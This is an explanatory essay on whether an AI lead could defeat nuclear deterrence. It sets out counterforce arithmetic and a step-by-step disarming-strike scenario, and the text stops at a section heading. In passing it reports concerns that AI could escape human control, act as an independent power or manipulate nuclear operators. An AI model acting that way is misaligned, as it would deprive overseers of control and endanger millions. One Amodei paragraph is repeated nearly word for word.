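# How AI could upend the balance of power and erode the value of existing strategic military assets

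## What makes a military asset strategic, and how it can lose its value

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states, which affects what each can force on the others or refuse them. Most of that strength comes from ordinary things such as factories, soldiers and fuel. Some of it depends on strategic assets, the few weapons and systems whose loss would change what a state can deter or achieve in a major war. Examples include a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, an aircraft carrier, and the radio network that would carry a president's order to a bomber crew. A single tank is not a strategic asset, because an army that loses one can fight much as before.

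Strategists disagree about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect these assets. Some expect it to make them easy to find, block, disable or outnumber, which would give a large advantage to whichever state leads in AI. Others expect nuclear deterrence to hold, expect only gradual change, or think the fear of a shift in power is more dangerous than the shift itself. They all use the same terms, mostly from the nuclear field, because the largest claims concern nuclear forces.

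### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act, by making it expect too much harm or too high a chance of failure. Nuclear weapons deter well enough that a state's safety depends less on its size. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the example of Russia on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, but the US has limited leverage over Russia on anything Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

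That protection lasts only while Russia has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Without it, even a large arsenal is a poor deterrent, because a rival that could destroy it all on the ground might be tempted to try. Such an attack, aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities, is called a counterforce strike. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, note that US war plans include the option of a counterforce first strike to limit damage to America in a nuclear war. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, they count only the United States and Russia as having pursued the ability to do this.

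Destroying an opponent's nuclear arsenal in a first strike is very hard. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) attributes this to the weapons themselves. They are small, so an owner can hide them. Each is so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic for the attacker. Missiles are also difficult to stop, so any that survive the strike will probably reach their targets.

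Experts have never agreed on how certain retaliation must be. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, estimated that a 5% credibility of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) cites the remark to explain how China relied for decades on credibility near the low end of that range. Its small force could not count on surviving an attack, so Beijing depended on "first strike uncertainty", meaning the attacker's doubt that it had destroyed every missile. Press points out that nearly all the other nuclear-armed states have rejected that standard for their own forces. China has also been moving away from it as it grows stronger, which suggests that governments prefer not to depend on a rival's doubts when they have a better option.

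### The forces, and who relies on which

The traditional nuclear force has three parts: missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Some states add missiles on trucks.

A silo is a hardened shaft in the ground that holds one missile. Satellites can photograph it, so it relies on concrete for protection, and better missile guidance has made that protection less effective. By Press's figures, two US warheads aimed at a hardened Russian silo had about a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now. If a hundred silos were attacked this way, an average of four would survive today, compared with 21 in 1985. The owner can save the missiles by launching on warning, which means firing them when sensors indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads land. However, a false alarm could then start a war. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the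 annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

A ballistic-missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and can hide underwater for months. Most strategists regard it as the safest part of a nuclear force. Bombers are easy targets on a runway, but they can take off on warning and, unlike missiles, turn back. A mobile launcher is a truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and it survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China have many mobile launchers, but the United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, it would be politically unacceptable to Americans to have nuclear missiles driven along their highways.

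These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026:

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers |
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 long-range, in silos and on trucks | 13 | 60 bombers |
| China | 620 | 343 in silos; 132 long-range and 300 shorter-range on trucks | 6 | 20 bombers |
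| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | none |
| India | 190 | 88 | 3 | 48 fighters |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | none | 36 fighters |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | 5, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | about 50 fighters |
| North Korea | 60 | number uncertain | none operational | none known |

(The US and Russian aircraft are long-range bombers only; both states also have shorter-range nuclear aircraft.)

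Counting launchers can overstate how many nuclear weapons a country has ready to use. China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but it stores most of its warheads away from its launchers. Only a third of its 300 shorter-range launchers have a nuclear role. Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 Chinese warheads were deployed with operational forces.

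### Four ways to lose value

An asset loses its value most directly when a rival finds it. A submarine or mobile launcher has little armour, so it is probably lost once an enemy knows where it is for long enough to aim and fire. Silos are in known locations and rely on hardening to survive, but they have become easier to hit. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was weakening both concealment and hardening.

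An asset can also lose its value without being destroyed, if an opponent can block its attack. A missile defence able to shoot down every incoming warhead, for example, would make the attacker's arsenal worthless.

The third way an asset can lose its value is through a failure of command. Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, people and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. In the United States it consists of more than 150 systems, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the 80,000 Hours interview. If those systems fail when leaders need them, working submarines and missiles may never receive an order to fire.

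Finally, an asset can lose its value when something much cheaper can defeat it. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. In 2025 Ukraine's security service hid small drones in cargo trucks, drove them deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers that Russia will struggle to replace. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who thought the raid might have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Kristensen and Korda later counted aircraft of the two main long-range types, whether or not they were ready to fly, and found a much smaller drop, from about 67 to 60 over the year.

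The cost ratio can also preserve an older weapon's value. The United States has historically needed several interceptors to stop one warhead reliably, and Acton and Panda observe that an adversary can add warheads far more cheaply than the United States can add interceptors. Adding warheads is a countermeasure, which is anything a state does to cancel an opponent's new capability. Other countermeasures include decoys, jamming and quieter submarine engines.

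An asset that loses value in one of these ways seldom becomes useless. In 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force. Iran kept firing, but after two opening waves totalling 150 missiles, its later waves numbered only in the tens. CSIS modelled a US counterforce strike on China in the 2030s, using a method Wu published in 2020. In the model, at most 22 Chinese launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads, even if China had enlarged its mobile launcher force and put it on high alert. Those warheads would still be devastating if used against American cities. But advocates of missile defence hope to stop attacks of about 30 warheads, so defences may be able to stop the warheads that survive a counterforce strike. The estimate of how many launchers survive depends heavily on the assumed chance of detecting each one, which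 no one outside the governments concerned can check.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a state hides 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance that none survives is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The average number of survivors is 50 × 0.05, or 2.5.

If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all 50 rises to 0.99^50, or about 60%. That still leaves a 40% risk that at least one launcher survives with its warheads. To be 90% sure of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8% against each. The owner can also build more launchers. With 100, an attacker with a 99% success rate against each has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to two US presidents, made the same point in a passage that Wu quotes, writing that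 an attacker would need "a kill rate very near 100 per cent".

The calculation holds only if each launcher's survival is independent of the others', and a single breakthrough could expose them all together. Suppose the attacker has built a new sensor with a 90% chance of working. If it works, the attacker finds and destroys all 50 launchers. If it fails, each launcher has a 50% chance of surviving. Each launcher still has a 95% chance of being destroyed (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95), and the average number of survivors is still 2.5. But the chance that none survives rises from 8% to about 90%.

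In the same example, the sensor fails one time in ten, leaving the attacker to face about 25 surviving launchers, ten times the average. A leader deciding whether to strike would have to know in advance whether the sensor would work, but only a war would fully test it.

The weapons in real forces do share weaknesses. China's mobile launchers, as Wu described them in 2013, spent peacetime in garrisons, so a surprise attack on the garrisons would have caught them without a search. They could also fire only from sites surveyed in advance, so destroying all the sites would have left any surviving missiles with nowhere to launch from. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. For part of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked them well, though never well enough to attempt a disarming strike.

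Britain is the extreme case because its entire nuclear force is four submarines, one of which is normally at sea with about 40 warheads aboard. If a surprise attack destroyed the others in port, Britain's ability to retaliate would depend on whether the attacker could find the one at sea.

### Why AI could be a shared cause

States that can afford it own several kinds of force so that they don't all share the same weakness. More accurate warheads threaten missile silos but not submarines on patrol, and better sonar doesn't help find missiles carried on trucks. An attacker has had to solve each problem separately and then strike all the forces within minutes or hours of one another. AI might weaken that safeguard, because the same advance in software could help to sift sonar recordings, search satellite images for launchers and break into command networks. Even if it helped more with some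 of these tasks than others, it could make the forces more likely to fail together.

What AI could do depends on how capable it becomes, and the terms for different levels of capability are loose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses "AI" for machines doing tasks that people once believed required human intelligence, and notes that the term's meaning keeps shifting towards whatever computers cannot yet do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it.

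As of December 2026, leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them. They have also settled famous open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. These systems are less dependable at open-ended work, where no quick test shows whether an answer is right, and they are not superintelligent.

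## The view that a large AI lead could overturn the balance of power

The best-known statement of this view is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). Better sensors would find the rival's nuclear weapons, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself quickly.

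Later writers distinguish an AI lead that would win conventional wars from one that would defeat nuclear forces, and some work out what an attacker would have to build.

### Two sizes of advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two advantages a state could gain from a large lead in AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance too. It would give the state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

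They name "superweapons" that could bring each kind of advantage. Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that knock out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly would take more powerful capabilities, such as sensors that expose submarines by making the ocean "transparent", AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops all retaliation. They also imagine a "fog of war machine" that would generate deceptions so elaborate that an opponent could not tell what was happening.

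The list gives no designs, costs or dates, so it is more useful as a guide to what to worry about than to what anyone can build. Their main argument is that superintelligence would be "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", letting its owner pursue every item on the list at once, along with weapons nobody has thought of. They write that a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs, but they expect rivals to threaten sabotage before any state gets that far.

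Subnuclear dominance would matter a great deal even if nobody achieved a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. For the same reason, they doubt the United States could threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the AI race but kept its arsenal, it could still protect its own territory but could no longer police the rest of the world. They are unsure whether AI could also disable the arsenal.

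RAND, an American research organisation, treats sudden breakthroughs as something to plan for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a list that he had drawn up with his colleague Joel Predd:

1. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon".
2. It might cause a systemic shift in what makes states powerful.
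3. It might help non-experts to develop dangerous weapons.
4. It might act as an independent power, beyond human control.
5. The race to build it might itself make the world less stable.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. This would fall short of a strategic monopoly, since the enemy would still have its missiles. A systemic shift would work more slowly, by changing whether hiding beats finding, whether precision beats numbers, or whether central command beats dispersed command. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first, which is in tension with Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Mitre calls the arrival of AGI "plausible" and gives no probability for any of his five problems.

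### A disarming strike, step by step

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an AI lead might defeat a nuclear arsenal, and it does not assume superintelligence. It describes a mid-2030s scenario in which one country can automate most engineering and office work while its rival cannot. To disarm the rival, an attacker has to meet six requirements at the same time.

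| Requirement | What has made it hard | What the AI leader might use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The rival can fire as soon as its sensors report an attack | Submarine missiles on low, fast paths; cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
| Destroy the submarines | The attacker must track all of them and hit them within minutes | Radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow each submarine |
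| Destroy the mobile launchers | They move and hide when on alert | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy the silos | Each takes almost a direct hit, and silo missiles react fastest | More accurate missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Small, accurate warheads that might kill tens of thousands |

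Pimpale argues that cost has blocked all six and that physics rules out none of them. This is only partly convincing, because money does not remove a leader's reluctance to start a nuclear war, although a much lower death toll might weaken it. Detecting a submerged submarine by satellite also depends on physics as much as on budgets.

The cost argument starts from the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. But much of the price of such hardware pays for design, testing and paperwork. A star tracker, which tells a satellite where it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, an estimate that relies on the accounts of two rocket companies.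 If the interceptor's cost fell from $10 million to $100,000 and the attacker still paid $1 million for each missile, the attacker would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

That example assumes a larger cost cut than the forecast does. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which only makes the two sides' costs equal. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut, and keeping the same advantage would take an even larger one if each warhead needs several interceptors, as it has in the past.

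However, the attacker needs interceptors only for missiles that survive its first strike. If the strike destroys nine in ten, a rival that spends $10 million on ten more missiles forces the attacker to buy just one more interceptor, plus the warheads to aim at the new missiles. Even at today's prices, this brings the two sides' added costs much closer together. Modest improvements in every part of the plan could therefore achieve more than a large improvement in missile defence alone, provided the strike does destroy nine in ten.

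In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that the attack would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when most of the rival's bombers, mobile launchers and submarines would be at known bases. The attacker would have to find a handful of submarines at sea and hit everything else before the rival's leaders could respond. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could land within about ten minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would intercept missiles launched by any surviving forces. Only the United States and China could attempt this, and it would take them two to five years after gaining a big enough lead in AI.

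An attacker would struggle to build on that scale without losing surprise. A rival that sees 100,000 interceptors going into orbit can move its launchers onto the roads and send more of its submarines to sea, for far less than the interceptors cost, and the attacker then loses the chance of an easy peacetime attack. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could disguise its orbital weapons, for instance as data centres in space. Alternatively, it could build openly, count on its AI to defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival can devise the next, and hope that the rival gives in without a war. Pimpale accepts that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable, and leaves open whether AI can speed up the production of hardware on this scale.

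### What the AI companies have published

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, has expressed the same doubt about deterrence. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems that are each as able as the best human experts. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he is "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" against it. He suggests it might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

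It might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He acknowledges that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

Amodei adds that nuclear deterrence could fail even if every missile still worked. An attacker might invade with a drone swarm and bet that the defender would not start a nuclear war over it. If the attacker was right, superiority in non-nuclear weapons would be enough to conquer a nuclear-armed state. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead in AI and to refuse to sell advanced chips to China, and his company supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies. These interests do not make his warning wrong, but they are a reason to examine it carefully.

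OpenAI has published a more guarded version, written by its staff rather than its chief executive. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching the level planners would otherwise expect around 2130. The US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines, due to serve until late this century, would face sensors about fifty years beyond anything expected in their lifetime. Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold figure and decline to predict whether or when it will come true.

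### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same worry about deterrence and conclude that states should not race to build superintelligence. Their title refers to calls for an American AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, because anyone who wants to race for that advantage must already believe this. They then ask what else would follow.

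For superintelligence to have this effect, they argue, it would have to bring a very rapid leap in military capability, and it would have to undermine nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or step in. But a leap of that kind creates three dangers for the state that attempts it:

- Rivals that expect to lose their deterrent have reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
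- A system that improves that fast is harder to control, and one that could overpower any military would be catastrophic to lose control of.
- Whoever controls the system at home gains the same overwhelming power over fellow citizens, which could end democracy in the country that won.

Secrecy does not solve the first problem. The leader loses its lead if rivals can steal the research, and rivals have more reason to use force if they cannot.

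Katzke and Futerman model the choice of whether to race as a "trust dilemma". In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival races, racing yields 1 instead of 0, and if the rival holds back, holding back yields 10 instead of 2.

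The payoffs also determine how much a state must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). The threshold is this low because winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

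So the conclusion holds only for governments that think victory would be nearly as bad as a shared race. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think so, but a government that trusts itself to control superintelligence and fears its rival's values may value victory much more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race partly on nuclear grounds, and notes that the mere impression that a rival could locate a country's weapons might undermine deterrence.

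### The argument in four premises

These writers disagree about policy, but the case for a decisive advantage rests on much the same chain of claims:

1. AI makes military research much faster or cheaper, and does so more for the leader than for its rivals.
2. That research produces ways to find, block, disable or outnumber strategic assets.
3. The leader fields them in sufficient numbers before its rivals can respond.
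4. The leader's government trusts them enough to use them, or to make threats that rivals believe.

The claim about research has the most evidence. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, calculate that at the rate of progress from 1994 to 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. (Pruet also co-wrote the OpenAI paper, so the two papers are not independent.) They also write that a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising approach to breaking a code, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. The agents would still find more working ideas per dollar even if each idea were a million times less likely to work.

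The comparison applies only where answers are easy to check. Generous and his colleagues say this is true of submarine detection, but a method that works on stored recordings still has to work at sea. Physical tests also limit how much AI can speed up a project. If they take up a fifth of the project's time and AI cannot shorten them, the project can go at most five times as fast.

Whether faster research would produce the necessary weapons depends on the asset, so submarines, trucks and command networks have to be considered separately. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warned that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret.

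National leaders might trust AI too little or too much. A cautious leader might never risk losing cities by relying on a system that only a war could fully test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that decision-makers may rely on AI's judgement in a crisis without seeing its blind spots or its openness to manipulation by an enemy. Such a leader could launch a disarming strike that was bound to fail. The argument also assumes that the leading state can control its own AI. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main point of disagreement between those who expect one state to dominate and those who expect AI to escape human control.

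Fielding the weapons before rivals respond matters most. Even brilliant research gives no decisive advantage if the other side has time to add missiles, change its patrols or copy the invention. Pimpale calls the speed of deployment the decisive variable, and Katzke and Futerman treat a rapid leap as a condition of the whole argument. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a construction programme of two to five years is the kind of slow, visible threat that Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to interrupt.

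*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay sympathetic to the view, argues that nuclear weapons mainly buy a state time to build more secure forces, and that only a state with capable AI can use that time well. By that reasoning, the United States probably could not disarm China even if it reached AGI first, because China has its own AI industry. Russia has a far larger arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might be more vulnerable in the long run, though more to economic decline and political collapse than to a first strike.

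## The view that nuclear deterrence will hold

Many specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that a lead in AI, however large, would let one state dictate to another that can still retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) make this case in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, and develop it in an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck, 2025) reports a consensus among experts who met at the University of Pennsylvania in October 2025 that AI is unlikely to prevent a second strike or suddenly allow total victory. This consensus shows where professional opinion stands but adds little independent evidence, since on this point the report cites only one chapter, by the political scientist James Fearon, from *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International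 Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

### A ceiling on coercion

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could make a state much richer and its conventional forces much stronger, but they argue that there would still be a limit to what that state could force a nuclear-armed rival to accept. If it threatened something the rival valued enough, such as the rival's territory or the survival of its government, the rival could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

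Contests between nuclear states therefore depend less on the balance of power than on what Winter-Levy calls the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the issue and will take greater risks over it. This is why the United States, despite its economic and military superiority, has so little leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. It has also been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though the US economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

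Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can keep raising the risk after its army has lost, because nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its forces. By this reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

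Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every loss. Acton and Panda point out that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has fought on for the regions Russia annexed and even seized some Russian territory in Kursk. A state with a large lead in AI could presumably take a good deal from a nuclear power too. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests it might do so by "salami-slicing", or making a series of demands that are each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This plan is risky because, as the essay acknowledges, nobody can reliably predict which demand would trigger one. That may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour.

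### Three routes to defeating a second strike

To remove the ceiling, a state would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways to do that:

1. Destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a "splendid first strike".
2. Disable its nuclear command and control, so that no order to retaliate gets through.
3. Block the missiles it launches in reply.

An attacker that almost succeeded at any of these could still face disaster. A first strike has to hit all the rival's forces at almost the same moment, and a single missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Disabling the command network leaves the weapons intact, so the attacker would have to destroy them before the network recovered. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to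 retaliate, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to trigger retaliation automatically. A missile defence would have less than 30 minutes to stop possibly hundreds of warheads, and each one that got through could destroy a city.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attacker can combine the three routes. A strike on the command network might delay retaliation for minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to search for the remaining weapons, and defences might stop the few missiles that survived. No single part would then have to be perfect, but the plan would be more complicated. Fearon thinks it would involve thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 independent steps all had to work and each was 99.9% reliable, the plan would succeed only about 37% of the time. If each was 99.99% reliable, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

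An attacker would build in backups to guard against single failures, but they would not help if the whole plan rested on a mistaken assumption. The attacker also cannot measure how reliable the steps are. It can test a missile on a range, but it cannot rehearse an attack on every Russian submarine and launcher at once. Nor can it safely try out malware on a rival's real command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to practise on a replica, whose accuracy would be limited by what it knew about a closely guarded system.

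### How far intelligence can go

Some of the obstacles come from how simple nuclear weapons are. Goldstein and Salib note that the first bombs contained no computing equipment and that missiles can work with 1950s technology. The weapons are not networked, so an AI system could not hack them directly. They are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders, which an advanced AI might be able to penetrate, preventing crews from receiving the order to fire.

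Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AI will produce the "wonder weapons" that some forecasters expect, or at least that they would bring easy victories. In war, each side tries to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on a brilliant deception, but the Allies could have encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. A better planner might have improved the odds but would still have been gambling. In Fearon's simpler example, a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI can know the choice before the order goes out.

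If the crew of a mobile launcher chooses its next hiding place at random, an adversary cannot predict where the launcher will go, but a satellite can still observe it arriving. How much an AI lead helps against hidden forces therefore depends heavily on sensors, which Weisiger's argument about strategy does not address.

Weisiger also doubts that speed would be decisive. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jammers and netting, and combat between capable armies destroys equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply limits what any new weapon can do. That evidence comes from two armies at roughly the same technical level, so it is a weaker guide to a war in which one side is decades ahead.

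He argues that even a nuclear monopoly might not bring political control, since the United States could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq despite overwhelming military superiority. However, a state that only wanted to disarm a rival or extract concessions from it would not need to govern it.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon summarises it, combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it, however advanced. Decoys would make the task even harder. Winter-Levy mentions the argument but is not sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, because a computer may still be able to solve particular cases of a generally intractable problem well enough, and an attacker needs an answer for only one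 rival's forces.

### Would a president trust the machine?

Lalwani asks what would happen if the technical problems were solved and officials told the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. To believe them, the president would have to accept that the system had detected every decoy and deception, including any that China had designed with its own AI. Acting on the claim would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation nobody had ever tested.

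History gives this argument some support. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, but did not use them to keep its monopoly. Winter-Levy thinks American leaders held back because they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. He adds that many leaders would fear nuclear war more than living with a rival that had won the AI race, because they know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad the alternative would be.

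Doubt about whether a first strike would succeed is a better safeguard in peacetime than in a crisis. A president who expects an attack within hours no longer sees waiting as safe, and may strike on much weaker assurances of success. Fearon considers mutual fear of attack a more likely cause of a first strike than a calm decision to exploit an advantage.

The safeguard also depends on who is in charge. In the discussion following *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argues that a government less concerned about its own civilians would be willing to attack with a smaller lead. An authoritarian state might therefore accept odds that a democracy would refuse.

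### Whether partial success is enough

Pimpale requires less of the attacker, which has to destroy "almost all" of the rival's weapons and avoid unacceptable damage in return. How much less depends on what counts as unacceptable, which has long been disputed.

Most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little. At current stockpiles, the remaining 10% would be about 440 Russian warheads or 62 Chinese ones, enough to devastate the United States. The opposing school favours "damage limitation", which has long been US policy. Its supporters see a very large difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty, and think a state that could limit its losses would make more believable threats.

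Fearon's auction helps to show why this matters for coercion. Suppose a government values winning a dispute as much as it values one of its cities. If it would lose twenty cities in a nuclear war, it should accept up to a 5% risk of war to win. If AI-assisted strikes and defences cut the expected loss to two cities, it should accept up to 50%. It could then outbid a rival whose expected losses had not fallen, and might win the dispute without firing a weapon. Military power would again decide the contest, by changing how much risk each side would accept.

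This calculation assumes that leaders count losses city by city. If losing even two cities is intolerable, as the other school believes, the risk they will accept hardly changes. Acton and Panda do not try to settle the dispute, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than eighty years and few crises have come close. Winter-Levy regards it as a political question that technology cannot answer. Partial success looks most useful in disputes over lesser stakes. It helps much less against a government that expects to be destroyed if it yields, since that government has little to lose by retaliating.

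### Other ways to deliver a weapon

A state that no longer trusted its missiles could look for other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon links it to Russian worries about American missile defence. He also suggests a state could hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits, or smuggle small ones into a rival's territory. Drug traffickers move huge volumes of drugs past border controls, and Ukraine got drones deep into Russia inside ordinary trucks.

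Goldstein and Salib describe how a desperate state could threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own soil. The detonation might cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm its attacker too. Even a perfect missile defence would be useless against this threat, because the weapons would not need to be delivered. A state might also rig its arsenal to launch automatically unless someone cancelled the order at regular intervals. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because an accident could set them off.

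These options have problems as deterrents. The weapons have to be in place before the attack. A smuggled bomb deters a rival only if the rival suspects it is there, and that suspicion could lead to a search or a war. A rival may not believe a threat to wreck the climate, since carrying it out would kill the people it was supposed to protect. Even so, an attacker that wanted to be certain of escaping retaliation would have to rule out all of these options, as well as find the submarines and launchers.

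### If the advance is very fast

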